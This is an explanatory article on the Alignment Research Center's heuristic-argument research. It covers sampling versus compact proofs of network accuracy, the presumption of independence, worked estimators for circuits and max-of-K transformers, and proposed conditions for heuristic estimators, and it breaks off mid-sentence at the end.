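# Heuristic Arguments, Surprise Accounting and the No-Coincidence Conjecture

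## Proofs, samples and explanations of what a network does

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity without proving anything about it. It takes account of the structure someone has pointed out, assumes by default that nothing else matters, and revises the estimate when someone points out more. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers and other subjects where proof is difficult. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit with no connection to the ARC Prize or its ARC-AGI benchmarks, wants to formalize this reasoning and apply it to neural networks, so that a program could deduce a network's behavior from its internals. Much of the work relies on surprise accounting, a way of scoring explanations in bits, and on the no-coincidence conjecture, which holds roughly that an outrageous regularity in a computation always has a short explanation.

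Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. He was later technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor. In 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director and that Jacob Hilton was staying on as vice-president of research.

### Networks, circuits and averages

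A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. It takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, and training consists of nudging the adjustable numbers until the outputs come out right. One of the simplest kinds is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of its layers multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies to every entry the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With two such layers the whole network is

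h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), output = W₃h₂ + b₃.

The entries of h₁ and h₂ are the network's neurons, and their values on a given input are its activations. ReLU makes the function nonlinear. Without it, the three matrix multiplications would reduce to one. For example, two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of x, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A Boolean circuit is like a neural network but simpler. Its inputs are bits, its gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and its output is a single bit, TRUE or FALSE. Neurons can compute these gates. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, and 1 − a is NOT a. Every Boolean circuit can therefore be rewritten as a ReLU network that computes the same function, so a question that is hard for circuits is also hard for networks. Theorists often prefer to state their claims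 for circuits because circuits don't involve real-number arithmetic.

Most of the questions that matter here are about the average output over inputs drawn at random by a fixed rule. Accuracy is the average of a score that is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The probability that a model produces some forbidden output is also such an average, and so is the fraction of inputs on which a circuit returns TRUE.

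If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the weights of the absolute-value network are enough to work out that its average output is 1/2, without running it. Nobody can do this for a large model. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems. He can measure how often it gets them right, but he cannot derive that rate from how the model works.

### Sampling

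The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on n random inputs and take the mean of the results. If the output has variance σ², the expected squared error of this estimate is σ²/n. Variances of independent draws add, so the sum of n outputs has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². In the absolute-value example σ² is 1/12, so 100 samples give a typical error of about 0.03, and reducing it to 0.003 takes 10,000. The formula does not include the network's depth or how complicated its workings are, which makes sampling hard for more sophisticated methods to beat.

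Sampling fails on rare events. If a network misbehaves with probability p, the chance that n samples contain no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). For a failure that happens once in a billion inputs, a million samples will contain no failures 99.9% of the time. If n samples contain no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is a poor guarantee against rare catastrophic outputs, which worry alignment researchers most. The estimate also holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples, so it may be of little use if the inputs change after deployment.

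### Proving a bound

A proof about a network covers every input, including rare ones. The obvious proof is to run the network on every input and record the results, which is exact but almost never feasible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding the network can make a shorter proof possible. Mechanistic interpretability is the practice of reverse-engineering a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

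The networks were transformers, the architecture behind language models, with only one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each read four integers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest, a task called Max-of-K with K = 4. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, and each model was trained on fewer than 2.5% of them. Across 151 models trained with different random seeds, the average accuracy was 99.92%.

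The models work in much the same simple way. An attention head gives each token in the input a weight and passes on a weighted mix. In these models, each increase of one in a token's value multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average, so the largest token dominates the mix. The rest of the head copies that token to the output, though it copies the smallest tokens unreliably.

To turn this into a theorem of the form "the accuracy is at least b", Gross and colleagues wrote programs that read a model's weights and return a number, and proved by hand that the number can never exceed the true accuracy of any model of that shape. The argument written by hand is short, and the record of running the program is long, so they measured the length of a proof by the floating-point operations that the program needs. They tried 102 strategies. Some of them, with averages over the 151 models:

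| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic: loop over triples of tokens | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: loop over pairs, worst case for the rest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with approximate matrices for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without the regrouping trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
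| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |
| Trivial: accuracy is never negative | almost none | 0% |

The cubic proof works well because its program only has to loop over triples made of the largest token, the last token and one other. Take the input 5, 9, 40, 12. Up to technicalities, the model must answer 40 here if it answers 40 on every sequence that ends in 12, has 40 as its maximum and contains at most one other value, either 5 or 9. Compared with brute force, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. The saving grows with the length of the input. For models that pick the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take some 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, while the cubic program certified 88.4% accuracy in under two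 minutes.

The bounds get much weaker for sub-cubic programs. These programs can't loop over all triples, so they treat parts of the computation separately and assume the worst about each. Suppose the model's margin of victory is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the program minimises f and g separately. If f is y and g is −y, the true minimum of the sum is 0, but the separate minima, at y = 0 and y = 63, add up to −63. No input has both values of y, but the bound has to allow for it. The regrouping trick moves the part of g that depends only on y into f, where it cancels. This raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same amount of compute.

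(At this size most of the sub-cubic programs need between 2²¹ and 2²² operations, whatever their theoretical growth rates. The shorter ones would earn their keep only on larger models, which Gross and colleagues did not test beyond a doubled vocabulary and longer inputs.)

Noise caused the most trouble. The 64-by-64 matrix of attention scores is very nearly rank one, with a main component about 620 times as strong as the next. But it is a product of several smaller matrices, and multiplying them out takes the computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the resulting bound was useless. This problem is general. The sum of 10,000 errors of size ε with unrelated signs is typically around 100ε, but a proof that uses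 only their size must allow for 10,000ε.

Proofs give looser bounds as networks get deeper. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs for deeper models, which would avoid writing a new one by hand for each model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the activations of all layers as combinations of a few features. The method then bounds the error after each layer by c times the error before it, plus whatever the layer adds, where c limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. With c = 2, ten layers can multiply an early error by about a thousand. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer but vacuous ones for the whole model.

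### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

One interpretation of these results, held by Gross and colleagues, is that a loose bound reflects a gap in understanding. In their data, the closer the attention table was to rank one, the tighter the bound at a fixed proof length, so proof quality can be used to grade an interpretation. If they are right, better interpretability should lead to better proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies this idea to an MLP. Checking an MLP on n inputs takes roughly n times as many operations as it has weights. The goal is a proof that takes only about as many operations as the number of weights plus n, which is close to the minimum for any proof.

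The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K project, concluded that proof is the wrong standard. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post published with the project's paper, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. To rule those out, it has to show that they do not combine to affect the behaviour, and mathematics has few tools for showing that.

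The digits of π are the standard example of apparent randomness that no one can prove. As far as anyone can tell, each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion, but no one has proved this, or even that the digit 0 appears infinitely often. People believe it because they know of no reason why 0 should be rare, but failing to think of a pattern doesn't prove that there is none. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble a message into a short string of bits, present the same difficulty by design. Their output looks random, and users rely on this, but no one can prove for a hash function in everyday use that the first output bit is 1 about half the time. Proving that no pattern exists is difficult because it means excluding every possible pattern, whereas one can prove that a pattern exists by exhibiting it.

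The same problem arises in ordinary interpretability. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one neuron responds to curves and feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. The weights between them suggest that the later neuron responds to curves because the earlier one does. A proof would also need to rule out a third neuron that cancels the first, an "anti-early curve detector". Researchers assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one, and this is considered reasonable.

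Gross and colleagues partly agree. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers, and they name "typical-case heuristic guarantees" as a possible solution. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one toy task on one-layer models with no MLP, and ARC funded the work. But the bounds are computations that anyone can rerun, and two years later the same problem appeared in the crosscoder work on a real, though small, language model.

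### What ARC wants instead

ARC proposes assuming a lack of structure instead of trying to prove it. An estimator would start by treating the parts of a computation as unrelated, correct for each connection described in an argument, and return a best guess. For the digits of π it would return 1/10. For the 10,000 errors it would estimate a total near 100ε, rising to 10,000ε if someone showed that the errors share a sign. Unlike a proof, such an estimate is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it, so confidence in it would have to come from a thorough search for structure. On the Max-of-K model, an early estimate of this kind approximated the error terms that the cubic proof bounds, and came much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs did.

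Such an estimate would also differ from one obtained by sampling, because it would come from the network's weights rather than from observed outputs. Since 2025, the concrete goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been to beat random sampling (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). This test is hard to fudge because sampling always gives an answer and its error is known in advance.

The explanation ARC has in mind is a mathematical object, perhaps a very large one, that a program can use and no person has to understand. In the Max-of-K work, people read the weights, found the algorithm and wrote the proofs, none of which would be feasible for a model with trillions of parameters. One plan is to write down a generic explanation with many free parameters and tune them by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network, so that the explanation develops alongside the model.

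In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bases the programme on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts the odds of that at "still less than 50-50".

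## The presumption of independence and the heuristic estimator

The presumption of independence is ARC's default assumption that two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states it for two events A and B. If you have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, you estimate the probability of both as P(A)P(B), and you revise that estimate if you notice a connection. For numerical quantities X and Y, you estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. The error in this estimate is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the covariance of X and Y, so presuming independence means guessing that the covariance is zero. Zero is the natural guess because, if you don't know how X and Y are related, you have no reason to prefer a positive covariance to a negative one.

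Terence Tao had already stated this rule in a 2012 blog post on why number theorists expect the abc conjecture (an unproved claim about the prime factors of a, b and a + b) to be true. He added that if events have an obvious correlation and no other suspected one, they should be treated as independent after conditioning on whatever causes that correlation. Christiano and colleagues keep both the rule and this refinement, and want to turn them into a computer program.

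### Two estimates and their revisions

The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) has three independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each inner AND is true on a quarter of inputs, so presuming that the two are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the probability that the whole circuit is true. But both inner ANDs contain x₂. They are both false when x₂ is 0, and when x₂ is 1 they reduce to x₁ and x₃, which are both 1 a quarter of the time. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is exact because x₁ and x₃ are independent. The difference between the two estimates, 1/16, is the covariance of the two inner ANDs.

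Overlooked connections can also make an estimate too high. Christiano and colleagues work through a three-input circuit whose output is the XOR of two AND gates, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Treating all gates as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of being 1, and the output a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, nearly a half. The true probability is 2/8, because the AND gates share an input and usually have the same value.

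Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we presume that x and x + 2 being prime are independent events, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so we expect about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many twin primes, though no one has proved this.

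The density needs correcting, because x and x + 2 are not independent when it comes to divisibility by small primes. Half of all numbers are odd, so the naive estimate gives a quarter as the chance that x and x + 2 are both odd. In fact x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so the chance is a half and the estimate has to double. For divisibility by 3, the naive chance that neither number is a multiple is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The true chance is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2, and the estimate falls by a factor of 3/4. In general an odd prime p excludes two of the p possible remainders, which gives a correction of

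(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

This is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and it quickly approaches 1. Multiplying the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn gives 2, 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and the product over all primes is about 1.32. The corrected density is therefore 1.32/(ln N)². Counts of actual twin primes agree with this density. A conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood, also unproven, implies that no further correction matters for large N.

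An estimate like this can be off by chance. It predicts about one and a half twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. If the pairs fall at random, there would be four or more about 7% of the time, so this count is no reason to doubt the formula.

Overlooking a connection can cause a much larger error. The naive argument for x and x + 2 also applies to x and x + 1, where it predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance, but not for the possibility that the person making it has missed something.

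Sometimes the missing consideration is hard to find. For a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very sparse solutions in positive whole numbers. We would expect about three solutions up to a million, but there are none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. Such reversals are rare. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the heuristic argument also predicts infinitely many sparse solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

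### The heuristic estimator

A proof verifier is an efficient program that reads a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy. It is an efficient program that reads a formal expression Y, which defines some real number, along with any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess at the value of Y. ARC's later notation for this guess is

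G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ).

Y could be the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶ or the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. If Y is a statement, it counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, and the estimator's output is a probability. Unlike a verifier, the estimator always returns a number. G(Y) is the default estimate, made without any arguments. For the first circuit above, G(Y) would be 1/16, and G(Y | π) would be 1/8 if π describes the shared x₂.

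The estimator takes a set of arguments because any one of them is open to revision. If Alice gives a reason to think that Y is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine them, and it isn't always obvious how. One example in the 2022 paper is a network of points joined by one-way roads, each with a number attached. The quantity to estimate is the sum, over all round trips that visit every point once, of the product of the numbers along the way. One argument uses the average number on the roads out of each point to get an estimate S_out, and another uses the average on the roads into each point to get S_in. The two estimates can differ a lot, and even have opposite signs. When all the numbers are positive, presuming independence once more gives the combined estimate S_in × S_out / S₀, where S₀ is the estimate from the average over all the roads.

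This is more accurate than both separate estimates on many kinds of random network, but it can do worse than S₀ when a few roads have very large numbers. Christiano and colleagues traced this to another overlooked connection. Both arguments amount to drawing roads at random, and drawing the same road twice violates both conditions at once, so the conditions aren't independent. Correcting for repeated roads fixed the problem.

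The definition alone requires very little of an estimator. A program that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best ones would qualify. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The program would return 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues therefore list coherence conditions that a reasonable estimator should meet.

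### Proofs, samples and degrees of belief

A valid heuristic argument can move an estimate further from the truth, whereas a valid proof guarantees its conclusion. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect either value, so we estimate A + B + C as 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the new estimate is worse than the old one. Heuristic arguments are, however, usually much easier to find than proofs.

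The difference from sampling is harder to define. A program that runs a circuit on random inputs and returns the average meets the definition of a heuristic estimator. It can also be more convincing than an argument, since nobody can have overlooked a key consideration. But if a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, we still don't know why. We would see the same outputs if someone had scrambled the circuit beyond understanding. Christiano and colleagues call sampling inductive, because it infers from the outputs that some cause must exist. They want deductive estimators, which work forward from the circuit's definition to its behaviour. They cannot define this distinction formally, and banning randomness wouldn't capture it, because a program could choose its test inputs by a fixed but random-looking rule and reveal just as little about the cause.

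A sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms f(x) illustrates the difference between deductive and inductive estimation. If someone computes one term and finds that it is 1 larger than expected, a deductive estimator should raise its estimate of the sum by 1, because that term is part of the sum. Someone reasoning inductively who computes a thousand random terms and finds that they all equal 7 will estimate the sum at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. The inductive revision is vastly larger, but it depends on the thousand terms being representative.

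A Bayesian's subjective probability is a degree of belief that ideally reflects everything the person knows. Mathematicians often have such beliefs about unproved statements, and Timothy Gowers (2023) argues that they are essential to research, because searching efficiently for a proof means judging which approaches are likely to work. A deductive heuristic estimate, by contrast, depends only on the arguments supplied. Suppose that beyond some point every prime anyone checked turned out to have no twin. A sensible Bayesian would soon stop expecting new twins, but a deductive estimator would return much the same density of twin primes until someone found a reason for the change. A Bayesian would also discount an argument chosen by someone who wanted a high answer, but the estimator's inputs don't include who chose the arguments or why.

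Existing formal theories that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, such as logical induction, mostly model learning from past cases. They would not raise the probability of the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above, though they would give arguments of that kind more weight over time if the predictions kept coming true.

### The open problem

The main question of the 2022 paper is whether any heuristic estimator "formalizes intuitively valid applications of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments". To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues start from examples, each with a quantity Y, an estimate μ and an informal argument for μ that people find convincing. An estimator G accepts the informal argument if it has a formal version π with G(Y | π) = μ.

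Nobody has defined "spurious", so they use examples where a large revision would astonish the experts, and presume that any argument producing one is spurious. The requirement is then that

there is a π such that G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ that includes π.

Once the estimator has been given the good argument, no collection of misleading ones should change its estimate much. The challenge is to find an estimator that satisfies this for as many examples as possible.

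What counts as close enough depends on the example. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function with a 256-bit output. If its outputs behave like independent random strings, each 256-bit input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of hashing to all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Computing a single hash shifts this probability by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

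A program could pass a test on any fixed list of examples by storing the answers, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a private test set. They had many conjectures to draw on. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because it is hard to rule out bias in their judgement without a formal standard.

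It is hard to design a heuristic estimator that accepts good corrections but rejects contrived ones. The Cramér model treats the primes as a random set that contains each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. This gives the naive density of twin primes, and to get the factor of 1.32 we must add the fact that primes are rarely divisible by 2, 3, 5 and so on. But if we may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, we can reach any conclusion by contriving the right property. Mathematicians can tell a contrived property from divisibility by 3, but no one has written down the rule they use.

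For some quantities the requirement may be impossible to meet. One example is the infinite sum of ±1/x^(2/3) over x = 1, 2, 3, …, where the signs follow no pattern. The sum almost certainly converges, and its default estimate is 0. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so someone can push the estimate as high as they like by correctly computing only positive terms. Letting a second person argue for a low value doesn't solve this in general. If a third of the numerators are +2 and the rest −1, each argument for a high value moves the estimate further than each argument for a low one, so the estimate goes to infinity even when both sides get equal time.

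Christiano and colleagues think that only badly behaved quantities are vulnerable in this way. They say that if the same trick worked on arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question. ARC's plans still depend on their being right. In a later overview, ARC proposes to use an adversarially robust estimator to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to keep training the model until the estimate is low enough.

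### A simple estimator and its flaw

The 2022 paper gives one concrete estimator. It applies to arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply real numbers, when the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest version estimates the mean of each gate in turn, taking the mean of a product to be the product of the means. For an input z, it estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1. A better version also tracks covariances and uses the exact rule that the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. In this version, an argument is a list of pairs of gates whose covariance is worth tracking. The estimator sets every other covariance to zero and combines arguments by merging their lists. Extending the method from pairs to larger groups of gates gives cumulant propagation.

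This meets all but one of the paper's conditions. The exception is that a good estimator should respect proofs, and this one can return a negative average for a square. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but that no argument lists the pair X and Z. Then the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

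The covariance of X and Z cannot be zero, because if both are that close to Y, they must be close to each other, with a covariance of at least 0.62.

One could have the program replace negative answers with 0, but Christiano and colleagues find this unsatisfying. It assumes that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones, which throws away information, and in a simple version the estimate of a sum no longer equals the sum of the estimates. A better fix is to fill in the missing covariance using the least structured distribution that fits the known values. This gives X and Z a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimated average of the square becomes 0.42. For covariances, this takes only moderately more computation. For interactions among larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. A similar estimator for Boolean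 circuits often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### An estimate for the max-of-K transformer

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) wrote an estimator by hand for one small network, closely related to the Max-of-K transformers for which Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds. The network reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64 and has to output the largest. Wu's estimator approximates the network's soft accuracy, which is the average probability the network gives to the right answer across more than 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs.

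The other nine numbers cause most of the difficulty. Each receives a little attention and slightly changes the output. Wu estimates how these effects are typically distributed, whereas a proof would bound them, and carries the distributions through the network. Each distribution is stored as ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To combine two distributions, the program computes the result for all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and groups them into ten new averages. Pairing every value in one distribution with every value in the other presumes that the two are independent.

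The program does this separately for each possible maximum v:

1. It reads off the attention scores from the weights. Given v and the last number in the input, their distributions are exact apart from the rounding into tenths.
2. It converts the scores into shares of attention, treating the scores of the ten numbers as independent.
3. It estimates how strongly the model favours each possible answer, by adding up what each input number contributes. A contribution is a share of attention multiplied by the effect of the number on that answer, and the program treats these two factors as independent.
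4. It converts the results into a probability for v and takes the average.

The overall estimate is the average over v, weighted by how often each v is the maximum. Some of the independence assumptions are plainly false. In step 3, for example, an input number's value affects both its share of attention and its effect on the answer.

Even so, the estimate is close. For a thoroughly trained model, the true soft accuracy is 0.99990 and the estimate is 0.99992. Guessing 1 would also have been close, so the shortfall from 1 is a better test. The true shortfall is 0.00010 and the estimated one is 0.00008. Wu then made 100 worse models by adding random noise to every weight, and on these the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. The estimate takes about three seconds to compute. Wu did not use its performance to decide how to modify it, so the fit is less likely to come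 from tuning.

The cubic proof of Gross and colleagues gave a lower bound of about 95% on the accuracy of models that were almost perfectly accurate, though those models read four numbers and the measure of accuracy was slightly different. But a proved lower bound can never be too high, while Wu's estimate usually is, which is a problem for anyone who wants assurance. Sampling is also more accurate than Wu's estimate on the noisy models. Wu measured their true accuracy by running each on 10,000 random inputs, which leaves a typical error of at most half a percentage point. Storing the distributions in finer slices consistently lowers Wu's estimate, so some of the overestimate may come from rounding.

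Wu had not worked out how much the explanation assumes, but strongly suspected that it relies on more coincidences than a model with so few parameters can justify.

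## Conditions a heuristic estimator should meet

Nobody knows how to write a good heuristic estimator yet, so ARC has tried to work out what conditions one would have to meet. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed six, four precise and two informal, and knew of no program that met them all. In the formulas here, Π is the set of arguments that G receives.

### Constants and linearity

If the quantity to estimate is a constant c, G should return it:

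G(c | Π) = c.

This condition applies only to a number written out explicitly. G(2 × 2 | Π) need not be 4 unless Π includes the multiplication, because G is supposed to use only the reasoning it is given.

Linearity requires that, for any constants a and b,

G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).

The average of X + Y is the average of X plus the average of Y, whether or not X and Y are related. A heuristic estimator G should therefore estimate X + Y by adding its estimates of X and Y, without needing any argument about how they are connected. A program that returns the midpoint of the best proved bounds fails this condition.

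Linearity makes it hard to fix one bad estimate without changing others. If a program replaces its estimate of −1.2 for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² with 0, it must also change its estimate of at least one term in the expanded square, and then every other estimate that includes that term.

### Respect for proofs

If someone proves that Y ≥ 0, it should be possible to turn the proof into an argument π such that

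G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.

Once G has the proof, no further argument can push the estimate below zero, however misleading it is.

Combined with linearity, this condition also covers proofs of upper bounds and equalities. A proof that Y ≤ h is a proof that h − Y ≥ 0, so h − G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 and the estimate can't exceed h. A proof that X = Y shows that X − Y and Y − X are both at least 0, so G must give X and Y the same estimate. A complete calculation of Y proves its value, so G must return that value.

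The trouble is that a proof can constrain quantities that no argument mentions. Suppose that X has mean 0, that the average of X² is 1 and that the average of X⁴ is 100. Then the average of (100X − X³)² is

10,000 − 200 × 100 + (average of X⁶).

A square can't have a negative average, so the average of X⁶ must be at least 10,000. With no information about sixth powers, cumulant propagation uses a default of about 1,500 and so estimates the average of the square at about −8,500. The remedy for missing covariances, using the least structured distribution that fits the known values, fails here because no such distribution exists. Suppose a normal distribution is modified to include a tiny probability ε of a huge value, around (97/ε)^(1/4). As ε shrinks, the result looks more and more like a plain normal distribution and the average of X⁴ stays near 100, but the average of X⁶ grows without limit.

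How hard the condition is to meet depends on which proofs G has to respect. Christiano and colleagues would consider it a major step for an estimator to respect even just the proofs that show a quantity is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

### Repetition, irrelevance and independence

Repeating or reordering arguments should make no difference:

G(Y | π₁, π₂) = G(Y | π₂, π₁) = G(Y | π₁, π₁, π₂).

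A heuristic estimator should not average the answers suggested by each argument, because repeating an argument would then give it more weight. If π is irrelevant to Y, adding it to Π should leave G(Y | Π) unchanged. This condition is informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant".

The presumption of independence is also informal. If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then

G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

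This rule is hard to extend to cases where Π gives partial information. Suppose three events each have probability 1/2, and each pair occurs together with probability 1/4. All three could still occur together with any probability from 0 to 1/4. The natural guess is 1/8, but there is no general rule for guessing about larger groups of events from arbitrary information about smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues think this is the largest difficulty in formalizing heuristic arguments that does not arise in formalizing proofs.

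They deliberately left out the condition that a new argument should never make an estimate worse:

|G(Y | Π, π) − Y| ≤ |G(Y | Π) − Y|.

Even an ideal estimator would break a rule that every new argument must improve the estimate, because a true fact about part of a sum can move the estimate away from the total.

### Linear programming on Boolean circuits

Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), starts from two conditions, linearity and respect for proofs. An algorithm can satisfy both when estimating the probability that a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Respect for proofs is the only condition that cumulant propagation fails.

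The algorithm treats the estimates as unknowns and lists the constraints on them, which are equations from linearity and inequalities from proofs. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, then finds values that satisfy all the constraints. A solution always exists because the true values satisfy them.

Linearity and respect for proofs usually allow many different estimates. Suppose that A and B are two wires in a circuit, each with an estimated probability of 1/2 of being 1, and let p be the estimate for the product AB. Simple proofs show that AB, A − AB, B − AB and 1 − A − B + AB are never negative, so the two conditions require only that p lie between 0 and 1/2. The presumption of independence would give p = 1/4.

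*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton, Neyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm has many drawbacks. For example, uninformative arguments change its estimates, which violates the condition on irrelevant arguments. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the paper says that linearity and respect for proofs "have stood the test of time" but are not enough to determine how G should behave.

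Neyman also discusses a condition borrowed from probability theory, called pulling out known factors. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(X | Π′) × Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) × G(Y | Π).

The inner estimate uses only arguments that the outer G already has, so the outer G should treat it as a known number. Testing this condition is difficult because it requires using G to estimate its own output, and the main condition in the 2024 paper has the same difficulty.

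### Errors that G cannot predict

A Bayesian's estimate today should equal the average estimate they expect to have tomorrow. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues argue by analogy that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and call this the principle of unpredictable errors.

The running example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument π₁₀₁ proves that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, so its sixth decimal digit is 5 and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. When all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

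The simplest formal version of the principle is iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

When G has been given π₁₀₁ but not π₁₀₂, its estimate of its own output given both should be 90.5, the same as its current estimate. The outer G could in principle use π₁₀₂, which appears inside the expression it is estimating, but it should use only the arguments supplied to it directly.

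Iterated estimation doesn't catch every predictable error. Suppose that an estimator reacts too weakly and moves only half as far as it should when it learns a digit. A 9 would raise its estimate by 2.25 instead of 4.5, and a 0 would lower it by 2.25. These revisions average out to zero, so nobody can predict their direction in advance. But once the digit is known, the remaining error is predictable, since the estimate is too low after a 9 and too high after a 0. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues exclude this with a condition called error orthogonality. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then

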